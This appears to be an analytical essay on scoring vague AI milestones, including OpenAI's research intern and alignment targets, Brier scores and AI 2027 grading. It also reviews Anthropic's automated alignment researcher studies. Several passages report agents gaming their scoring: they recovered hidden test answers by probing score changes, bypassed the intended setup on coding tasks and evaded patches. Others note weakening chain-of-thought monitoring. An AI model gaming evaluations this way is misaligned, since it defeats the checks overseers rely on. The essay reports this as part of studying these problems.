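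In November Epoch tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's test is harder than OpenAI's milestone because the models had to work on their own and meet an employee's standard, which is higher than an intern's, and because supervisors expect to send an intern's work back. Epoch's choice of tasks also made failure more likely. Before the October test, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, have reason to stop delegating tasks that agents can't do, so performance on a typical mix of research work probably lies between the two sets of results. Hong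 and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, the kind that OpenAI's definition covers, than at open-ended work.

### The verdict under each reading

OpenAI very probably met the milestone on the lenient reading, which requires only that the system complete some tasks of 16 to 40 hours, with as much direction as it needs, and that researchers benefit from using it. By October, agents could finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A researcher can divide a three-day task into half-day pieces, check each one and correct the agent along the way, and it would be surprising if that never worked. The claim would be easier to believe if OpenAI had described one such task from start to finish.

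The evidence that researchers benefit from agents is indirect but fairly good. In a survey of 101 people in the November report, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. EconoTimes adds that the median researcher would alternatively give up 30 percent of the team's computing power. The question was hypothetical, and researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment. But few people would say they'd give up 40 percent of their team for a tool that took more time than it saved.

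According to The Rundown AI, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Grendel1209 argues that the flat number of experiments at OpenAI is a reason to doubt the conclusion. However, the lenient reading of the milestone requires only some gain rather than a near doubling.

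The published evidence doesn't settle whether the middle reading is met. That reading limits human help to a tenth of the time the task would otherwise have taken, or 2.4 hours for a 24-hour task. OpenAI's September figure counts how many successful tasks involved an intervention but not how long people spent intervening, so a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of help.

We can roughly estimate the total success rate, with and without help. If over half of successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved help, the total rate was more than twice the unaided rate, which would be more than 70 percent using October's unaided rate of 35 percent. But the September figure for help covers an earlier period and uses a different method, and the total would be lower if agents needed help less often by October, as they may have. The rate for tasks of several days is probably lower again,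 and some of the successes would have taken too much human time to count. The total could therefore be above or below the one half that this reading requires. Agents must also pass across several kinds of work, which is doubtful given the gap between 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for serving code.

OpenAI almost certainly missed the strict reading, which requires agents to complete more than half of these tasks without help. In October, after the deadline had passed, agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. That success rate was about a quarter lower than for two-to-four-hour tasks. If it kept falling at that rate each time task length doubled, it would be about 27 percent for tasks of eight to 16 hours and 20 percent for tasks of 16 to 32 hours. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and researchers might delegate only the most suitable of their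 long tasks. But to pass, agents would have to be much more reliable on tasks that take days than they were on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The published evidence does not include the unaided success rate on the 16-to-40-hour tasks that researchers delegated in September 2026, or the number of those tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the rate was half or less, OpenAI did not meet the milestone on the strict reading. A higher rate would be surprising, and would leave two other conditions to check. The first is that the system must do every part of the work, including designing experiments. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of what its agents wrote, though this may understate the agents' role in planning, since a plan is usually much shorter than the code that carries it out. The second is that the system must run on hundreds of thousands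 of GPUs, as Altman's post described, and OpenAI has not said whether it does.

OpenAI could probably produce the missing figure without inventing a new method. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), written mostly by people who work at OpenAI, used an automated system to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the requests that people send to Codex, the company's coding agent. It found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The study counted requests whether or not Codex completed them, but it shows that OpenAI can already identify the longer tasks.

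## Calculating a score when a forecast has several readings

OpenAI very probably met its intern milestone on the lenient reading and almost certainly missed it on the strict one. Anyone who put a probability on the milestone in October 2025 therefore has two very different scores, and choosing between them requires settling what "intern" meant. A little algebra splits a score into the part due to the forecaster's judgment and the part due to the vague word.

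### The Brier score

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters could often get better marks by "playing the system" than by saying what they expected. To fix this, Brier scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

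Brier's original formula adds the error in the probability that an event happens to the error in the probability that it doesn't, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) counts only the first error and runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, Brier's sample of ten rain forecasts scored about 0.10. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones could have scored no better than 0.21, by forecasting 30 percent every time.

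The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. If the penalty were the plain gap, they would expect an average of 0.42 by saying 70 percent but only 0.30 by saying 100 percent, so they should exaggerate. With the squared gap, they expect 0.21 by being honest and 0.30 by exaggerating. More generally, someone who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of

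q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on what the forecaster says, and it is zero only when p equals q. In *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2007) call a rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Brier wrote, less formally, that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself".

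### The cost of vagueness

All of this assumes that we know whether the event happened. With a vague milestone, it may have happened on some readings and not on others. Give each reading a weight for how much it should count, with the weights adding up to 1, and let w be the total weight of the readings on which the event happened. A forecast of p scores (1 − p)² on those readings and p² on the rest, so its average score is

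w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p² = (p − w)² + w(1 − w)

This is the earlier equation with w in place of q. The term (p − w)² is the forecaster's own error. The term w(1 − w) is the penalty for vagueness, which no forecaster can reduce because it doesn't contain p. It is zero when every reading gives the same answer, and its maximum is 0.25, when the weight splits evenly between yes and no. But whoever writes the milestone can reduce this penalty by defining the words in it before anyone knows the outcome.

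For example, suppose an optimist gave the intern milestone a 70 percent chance, a skeptic gave it 20 percent, and it came true on readings with a total weight of 0.6.

| Method | Optimist (70%) | Skeptic (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading only (did not happen) | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Lenient reading only (happened) | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Average over readings, w = 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Partial credit, outcome = 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

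The optimist's average score of 0.25 consists of 0.01 for error and 0.24 for vagueness. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50 percent would also have scored 0.25.

The skeptic wins easily on the strict reading and loses easily on the lenient one. Vagueness adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels when we compare them. The optimist's average minus the skeptic's is 0.45 − w, where w is the weight given to the readings that came true. The optimist therefore has the lower, better score if w is above 0.45, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and the skeptic does if w is below it. Two judges might agree on every fact about OpenAI's agents and still name different winners because they disagree about the definition, with one giving 40 percent of the weight to the readings that came true and the other giving 50 percent.

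The actual milestone is close to this situation. If the strict, middle and lenient readings have equal weights, w is one third if OpenAI missed the middle reading and two thirds if it met it. The skeptic wins in the first case and the optimist in the second. The published evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI met the middle reading, so we can only compare expected scores. The optimist has the better expected score if the chance that OpenAI met the middle reading is above 35 percent.

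Averaging also changes the probability a forecaster should give in advance. Someone who thought the lenient reading 90 percent likely, the middle one 40 percent and the strict one 5 percent should answer 45 percent if the three count equally. That looks like the answer of someone with no firm view, although this forecaster was nearly sure about two of the three readings. Publishing all three numbers would tell readers much more and add only one line.

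### Ways to score a disputed milestone

The simplest method is to choose one reading and ignore the others, and it works best when done early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", defining the phrase partly from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so that readers can later judge whether the prediction came true. The weakness is that whoever chooses the reading may also decide whether the forecast counts as correct. Here the author thinks the prediction is unlikely to come true, so Anthropic might prefer another definition. But the author published the choice before the outcome, when Anthropic could still object. After the outcome, our optimist would pick the lenient reading and our skeptic the strict one, and both could defend the choice as a fair use of the word "intern".

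Averaging over readings avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but someone has to set the weights. Even equal weights depend on how the readings are listed. Suppose OpenAI missed the middle reading, so that the skeptic is ahead. If someone now splits the lenient reading into two slightly different versions, two of the four readings came true. That raises w, the total weight of the readings that came true, from one third to one half, and the optimist wins without any new evidence. Judges therefore need to fix both the list and the weights before they look at outcomes. They could, for instance, show the original claim to people who don't know what happened, ask what each person takes it to mean, and weight each reading by the share of people who choose it. It is already late to do this for the intern claim, since most people who follow AI closely have heard that OpenAI declared success.

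Partial credit treats the outcome itself as a fraction. If the milestone was 60 percent met, the optimist's 70 percent is off by only 0.1 and scores 0.01, which looks almost perfect. Partial credit ranks forecasters on the same question exactly as averaging does, because it leaves out only w(1 − w), which doesn't depend on the forecast. Across different questions, though, leaving out that term makes vague claims look like good forecasts. A pundit who makes ten claims so vague that each is half true, and says 50 percent every time, gets a perfect score of zero, while averaging over readings would give 0.25. Partial credit also treats the forecast as a predicted fraction of the milestone, but the optimist's 70 percent was the probability that OpenAI would build an intern.

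The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, gives partial credit without using probabilities. Each edition makes roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48 percent if partials get no credit, 57 percent if they get half credit and 67 percent if they count as hits. Some partials don't come from vague wording. One forecast about opposition to data centers was graded a partial because the opposition did become a campaign issue, but the forecast also called for an effect on the 2026 election results. A forecast that two things will both happen is false if only one does, though half credit may be a reasonable reward for attempting a harder forecast.

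A judge can also report each forecaster's range of scores instead of combining the readings. The range is 0.09 to 0.49 for the optimist and 0.04 to 0.64 for the skeptic. This is the most honest summary of a single disputed milestone, but it can't show who forecast better, because whenever the readings disagree, the higher forecast scores better on those that came true and worse on the others. Anyone can also widen a range by adding a far-fetched reading, so the judge still has to justify the list of readings. Ranges are more useful over dozens of questions, since one forecaster may score better whichever readings the judge uses.

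Finally, a judge can void the question and treat the forecast as if it had never been made. This is fair when the question has no sensible answer, but it biases the score when the unclear cases differ from the clear ones. Suppose a company makes ten claims and gives each an 80 percent chance. Four clearly come true, one clearly fails, and five end in disputed near misses. If the judge voids those five, the company has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, and exactly 80 percent of its remaining claims came true. If the near misses count as failures, its score is 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50 percent every time. Voiding also gives the company a reason to word its claims vaguely, since its failures may then never count. OpenAI's success rates for its agents have a similar weakness, because they leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

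It is often better to leave a verdict open, and state what would settle it, than to void the forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in *Situational Awareness*, an essay that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict. A grader who does this can still make mistakes, but can't as easily invent a new test when the evidence arrives.

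### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

Some forecasters describe a path instead of a single event. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027, in which AI takes over coding and then quickly becomes superintelligent. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. It concluded that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

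Individual results varied widely. The scenario had OpenAI's annualized revenue reaching $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached the predicted $500 billion, but in October instead of June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5. Scoring each prediction only on whether it came true on time would mark the revenue right and the other two wrong. Measuring the pace shows that the valuation was about four months late and that the SWE-bench score made only about a fifth of its predicted gain.

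But the total depends on the weights as well as the readings. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, most of which was growing about as fast as predicted, and the authors preferred the category figure because it gave computing power less weight. That reason is sensible, and it led them to the less flattering number. But they gave it after seeing the results, and someone who wanted a higher score could have found a sensible reason to use the median.

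One prediction, about METR's 80 percent time horizon for coding, had two versions. This horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. The authors published a score for each version. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they originally graphed, which contained an error. The lower score is the fairer grade for what they told the public, since readers in 2025 saw the graph. The higher score is more useful for checking their model.

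A pace score can also make a wrong starting estimate look like slow progress. Suppose forecasters think that AI makes software research 1.2 times as fast, and predict 1.4 times by the end of the year. They later learn that the true figures were 1.0 at the start and 1.2 at the end. The speedup grew by as much as they predicted, but it only reached the level they thought it had started from, so its pace against their original path is zero. In a similar case, the *AI 2027* forecasters rated this kind of speedup as behind pace mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025.

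The authors had to interpret the wording of the qualitative predictions. The scenario said that coding agents would increasingly take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack or Teams. The authors found that neither was used especially heavily, but people were giving agents more autonomy, so they judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct. Most readers probably cared about the spirit, but the authors were grading their own prediction and counted a partly correct one as correct. They were stricter about their claim that extreme incidents, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would stop. They raised the "MechaHitler" episode, named after what xAI's chatbot Grok called itself, as a possible counterexample. Their prediction excluded behavior that users had deliberately prompted, and this episode was partly prompted, so they left the question open.

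The 65 percent also doesn't measure how good the authors were at forecasting, because a scenario has no probability attached. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them wrote that *AI 2027* was roughly their "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction" when it came out, meaning they saw about one chance in five that things would move at least that fast. This author expected slower progress, so falling behind the scenario counts little against them, though it does count against anyone who took the scenario as the authors' best guess. And since the most dramatic events come in 2027, even a perfect pace in 2025 would have been little evidence about whether they will happen.

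In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. The higher figure alone doesn't show that AI had sped up, because the set of predictions had changed. The group had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which probably raised the result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which probably lowered it. Their biggest miss was on public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they had chosen showed no change, although AI seemed to them much more salient than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right about the survey, but they still reported the prediction as a miss, and a new measure should apply only to new predictions.

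Nobody can score OpenAI's intern milestone by pace. That would require a quantity to track and a predicted path for that quantity, and OpenAI gave neither in October 2025.

### When the claimant gave no probability

If a forecast gives no probability, a judge can still say whether the event happened on each reading. This assesses the claim but doesn't measure the forecaster's skill, since someone who predicts only safe things will nearly always be right. The State of AI Report's 48 percent has the same limitation, because it would be excellent for bold predictions but poor for easy ones.

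A scorer can also ask readers what probability the claimant's words conveyed. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to 14 documents about international politics, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. The forecasts were at least as vague as OpenAI's. One said that a crisis would probably end with Iran "backing down". The researchers asked several readers what probability each document implied, regardless of their own beliefs, and averaged the answers. Other people then judged whether each event had happened, without seeing the forecasts. When two of these judges both reached a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time. Of 237 events, 187 were assigned an outcome. The remaining fifth were left out of the scores, which risks bias, as voiding always does.

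The method produced sensible results. Of the events that readers had placed at about 90 percent, 80 percent happened. Across all probability levels, the share of events that happened differed from the inferred probability by 11 percentage points on average. This check, called calibration, needs many forecasts, but OpenAI has made only a handful of dated claims about automated research. A researcher could pool similar claims from several companies, but the result would measure the industry's calibration rather than OpenAI's.

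Lehner and colleagues also warn against judging such documents by their average error. Analysts rarely publish forecasts that are nearly certain either way. If someone publishes only forecasts of about 75 percent, and three quarters of them come true, the average Brier score is still 0.19. A weather forecaster can score much better with no more skill, because some days are easy to predict. AI companies also choose which goals to announce, and probably leave out most of those that look trivial or hopeless, so their scores would be worse for the same reason.

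The score for a single claim can vary widely depending on the probability inferred from its wording. If readers of Altman's "plausible" gave answers from 20 to 80 percent, as Kent's colleagues did for "serious possibility", his Brier score would range from 0.04 to 0.64 on both the lenient and the strict reading. Complete agreement about what an intern is would therefore not narrow the range.

A partial number, such as a lower bound, is much more useful. A forecast that an event is more likely than not will score below 0.25 if the event happens and above 0.25 if it doesn't. Clark's "60%+" for AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 narrows the possible scores further, to 0.16 or better if it happens and 0.36 or worse if it doesn't.

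## From aligning superintelligence to AI research and safety in general

A score applies only to the milestone that someone set. OpenAI's first dated target in this area, set in July 2023, was to solve superintelligence alignment, while its current targets are about automating AI research. If the automated AI researcher arrives in March 2028, that will be a major achievement, but it won't by itself mean that OpenAI met its 2023 target.

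### The 2022 plan and the 2023 target

OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research initially had no date. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues described how OpenAI would try to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow human intent. OpenAI would train AI systems using human feedback, train them to help people evaluate AI's work, and train them to do alignment research. Leike and his colleagues thought it would be very difficult to find an alignment method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They therefore proposed building a system that could make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can" and having it develop better methods.

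The authors said they didn't know when models would be capable enough to contribute meaningfully to alignment research. They expected that "narrower" systems, with human-level ability only in the relevant fields, would be enough and would be easier to align than general ones. But they admitted that the least capable model that can help might already be too dangerous to use unless it is aligned first.

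OpenAI's July 2023 announcement set two targets but gave a deadline for only one. OpenAI wanted to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, by July 2027, or "mid-2027" as Leike put it. It planned to do this using a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", but gave no date for building one. OpenAI could therefore build the researcher and still miss its deadline, if the researcher was not good enough or arrived too late to finish the work.

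The 2023 target was harder than the 2022 one. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had chosen superintelligence over AGI to stress a much higher level of capability, and that it chose "the more difficult target" because it was very uncertain how fast AI would develop. It also added a deadline, which would let outsiders say it had failed if it missed the date. Both changes suggest that OpenAI was not trying to protect its claim from evidence.

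By OpenAI's own test, success requires evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI hoped that even if it failed to reach very high confidence in its solutions, its findings would still let everyone "plan appropriately", which would be useful but would not count as success.

OpenAI also warned that its research priorities would "evolve substantially as we learn more about the problem". This covers a change of method, such as relying less on one way of monitoring models and more on another, but not a change of problem, because OpenAI was describing what it would do as it learned more about the same one.

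OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on other risks such as misuse and bias. A chatbot that refuses more harmful requests therefore doesn't count toward the 2023 goal unless someone can show that the same method would work on AI much smarter than people.

### What the automated alignment researcher would do

Leike gave the fullest description in the AXRP interview that July. The system would take over one type of task after another, rather than replace employees one by one, and people would concentrate on the rest. Leike wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks to get a lot of work out of the system.

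Simple arithmetic explains why those numbers are so large. Suppose people spend no time on the automated tasks and as much time as before on each of the others. If a is the share of the work that AI does, a team's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a). Automating half of the work doubles output, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99.9 percent multiplies it by 1,000. Most of the benefit comes from the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate.

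Leike divided the tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine learning work, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second includes deciding which experiments would help people oversee AI, or how to make progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Leike expected the field to automate the first group whatever OpenAI did about alignment, and saw the team's job as automating the second. OpenAI's later definition of a research intern, which covers well-defined tasks under human direction, mostly describes the first group.

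Leike said that the system wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks and combine the results. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, replied that working out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty, so a system that did only small tasks could hardly do 99.9 percent of the work. Leike agreed that this kind of thinking matters, but thought that people could put the broader goal into the system's instructions and judge each proposed step as it came, without waiting four years to find out whether a direction was good.

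Leike insisted on a trustworthy system because a smart but misaligned one might recommend techniques that, if adopted, would give more power to itself or a related system. So the team needed ways to distinguish an automated researcher that was trying to help from one that was pretending to. The team didn't need the most capable system possible, and Leike was willing to accept a less capable one if it was more trustworthy.

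In Leike's plan, even a trustworthy human-level automated researcher would first work out how to align its own next version, rather than start on superintelligence right away. That version would be smarter and could align the one after it.

### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI, which then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI continued alignment research but no longer had a team built around the four-year goal.

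In October 2025, OpenAI announced its next major research targets, an automated intern and an automated AI researcher. The table compares the targets. Its entries for the later two combine OpenAI's descriptions from 2025 and 2026.

| Target | What would exist | Skill level | Subject | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 plan | A system that does alignment research | Faster and better than humans | Aligning AGI | None |
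| Automated alignment researcher (2023) | A system that does alignment research | Roughly human | Aligning superintelligence | None |
| Superintelligence alignment (2023) | A solution to the core technical challenges | Must work on AI much smarter than humans | Aligning superintelligence | July 2027 |
| Automated research intern (2025) | A system that does well-defined research tasks | An intern's | AI research | September 2026 |
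| Automated AI researcher (2025) | A system that delivers larger research projects | A "legitimate AI researcher" | Deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |

The most important difference is that the 2023 goal, which had a deadline, was to solve a problem, while both later targets are to build systems. A company can build a system on schedule and still not have solved the problem it wanted the system for.

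Between 2023 and 2025, the automated researcher's planned job also broadened from alignment alone to AI research in general, including alignment. This makes the skill levels hard to compare, because a "legitimate AI researcher" may be about as capable as a "roughly human-level" alignment researcher, but in a different specialty. OpenAI now aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, even though in 2023 it expected to have solved superintelligence alignment with the help of one eight months earlier, by July 2027.

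OpenAI connected the two subjects in its September 2026 announcement, writing that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." The word "can" might mean that the system will be good at alignment research, or only that people could assign it some. Either way, OpenAI doesn't say in this sentence that anyone will solve alignment, or by when.

Alignment is still an important part of the new target. In the same announcement, OpenAI said the automated researcher would advance "deep learning and alignment". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says OpenAI's first priority is to build the researcher, work with it on the alignment problem and keep people involved. Pachocki adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has chosen not to focus on this because it considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent.

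The new target has no separate test for alignment. OpenAI could declare the March 2028 milestone met because a system delivers large projects that make models more capable, even if the system contributes little to alignment. Neither the September announcement nor Pachocki's essay mentions the four-year goal.

### When progress on one counts for the other

Progress toward an automated AI researcher counts toward the 2023 goal only if several things are true:

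- The skills carry over, so a system that is good at improving AI is also good at alignment research, including the choice of what to study.
- People can rely on its alignment work, because they have good reason to trust the system or can check the results themselves.
- Somebody gives it enough alignment work to do, along with the computing power to do it.
- The results arrive before the same system helps to build models that are too capable for them.

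There is a fairly strong case that skills carry over between alignment research and machine learning research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 post in which Leike observed that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research is similar to time spent on machine learning research. For example, an agent that can diagnose a failed training run can do so whether the run was meant to make a model smarter or more honest.

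Pachocki goes further, saying that concrete progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as alignment research and was key to the first AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, became possible only because companies built models that reason this way.

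Leike also argued in the AXRP interview that far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, so alignment would gain more if automation helped both groups equally. This is a good argument as long as the help is equal, but a company decides how much computing power its automated researchers spend on each subject, and it has commercial reasons to favor capability.

The similarity between the two kinds of research is also the main reason for concern. In the 2022 post, Leike wrote that by the time a system makes significant contributions to alignment, machine learning research may itself be "already getting automated". A response on the forum LessWrong to Pachocki's essay, also titled *An Alien Mind*, makes a similar point about OpenAI's present plans. Self-improving AI and an automated alignment researcher seem to become possible at about the same time, which the response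 regards as bad news. If so, alignment research would get no head start. OpenAI says it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

Checking the work is harder still. People can test an agent's proposal for making a model better at coding by training the model and testing it. But if the agent proposes a way to keep a much smarter model honest, there may be no such model to test yet, and a dishonest one might pass the test. Leike believed that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, as it is easier to recognize a good paper than to write one. But Leike also said that alignment researchers disagree about a great deal, and that for these tasks "we just don't have ground truth".

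Pachocki gives a technical reason to expect the gap to persist. Current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. An automated AI researcher trained this way will probably become good at capability research before it becomes good at the vaguer parts of alignment research. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, its main way of checking how its models behave in new situations. That makes an automated researcher's work harder to trust when OpenAI plans to rely on it more.

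So the intern and the automated AI researcher should count as progress on the machine learning half of what Leike described. They would count toward the dated goal only if they produced alignment results that outside experts found convincing. OpenAI hasn't said that meeting its new targets would satisfy the old one. If it did, it would be replacing the old goal with a different one, because building a system that can work on superintelligence alignment doesn't "solve" it under any reading.

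### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The term "automated alignment researcher" has come to refer to existing systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses it for nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others and a server that scored its ideas. Anthropic gave each copy a vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools, and let it propose and run its own experiments.

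The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for AI smarter than people. The score is the share of the possible improvement over the teacher that the strong model achieves. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model could reach 80 percent if it learned from correct answers. If it reaches 65 percent by learning from the teacher's answers, it scores 0.25.

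Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they hadn't worked on while developing it. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

The best evidence about practical use is less impressive. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report trying one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgments. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and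 data used to develop them.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In one case, they worked out hidden test answers by changing a single prediction and watching whether the score went up. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher or the strong student. Wen and colleagues patched the setup, but the agents found new ways around it. People caught these tricks because they could still understand what the agents had done, and Anthropic warns that they may not always be able to.

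In August a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten known alignment failures for up to 48 hours. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write down how the method worked before seeing any results, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the study excluded any method that significantly lowered the small model's scores on three tests of general ability.

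A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53 percent. This stops an agent from scoring well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

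The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how someone measures a task instead of doing what they want. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks are much better than the single production test in April.

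The comparison with people is weaker than the average scores suggest. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. But that compares the best of many agent attempts with the average human attempt. Anthropic says the best agent method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The 28 human researchers, who worked on this and six other failures, had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and see a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

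One experiment resembles Leike's plan for having each AI align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 was assigned to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The result is striking, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The two models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so this was a very small step in the series that Leike hoped would lead to superintelligence.

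### What these results leave out

The two studies show that AI agents can do useful alignment research when someone has already defined the problem and built a reliable way to score solutions. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The agents came up with their own methods rather than just running other people's experiments. Agents that Chen and colleagues gave a human researcher's idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

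Anthropic says that its April results are "certainly not a sign" that AI models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. The August study has circulated under two titles. One says that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures", and the other, which is more accurate, says that they can "mitigate well-characterized alignment failures". Anyone who knew only the first title and OpenAI's use of "automated alignment researcher" in 2023 might think that the 2023 target had been met.

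Several of the ten failures, such as social bias and compliance with jailbreaks, also occur in current models, and OpenAI explicitly kept the problems of current models separate from its 2023 goal. Deception and power seeking are more relevant to superintelligence, but the study measured them mostly in models with two to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Those models are far less capable than the agents fixing them, whereas the 2023 problem was how people could supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

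Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) acknowledge limits to their method in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version with the broader title. Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after a model has been working for days, which would make it too slow for an agent to try hundreds of fixes. Alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

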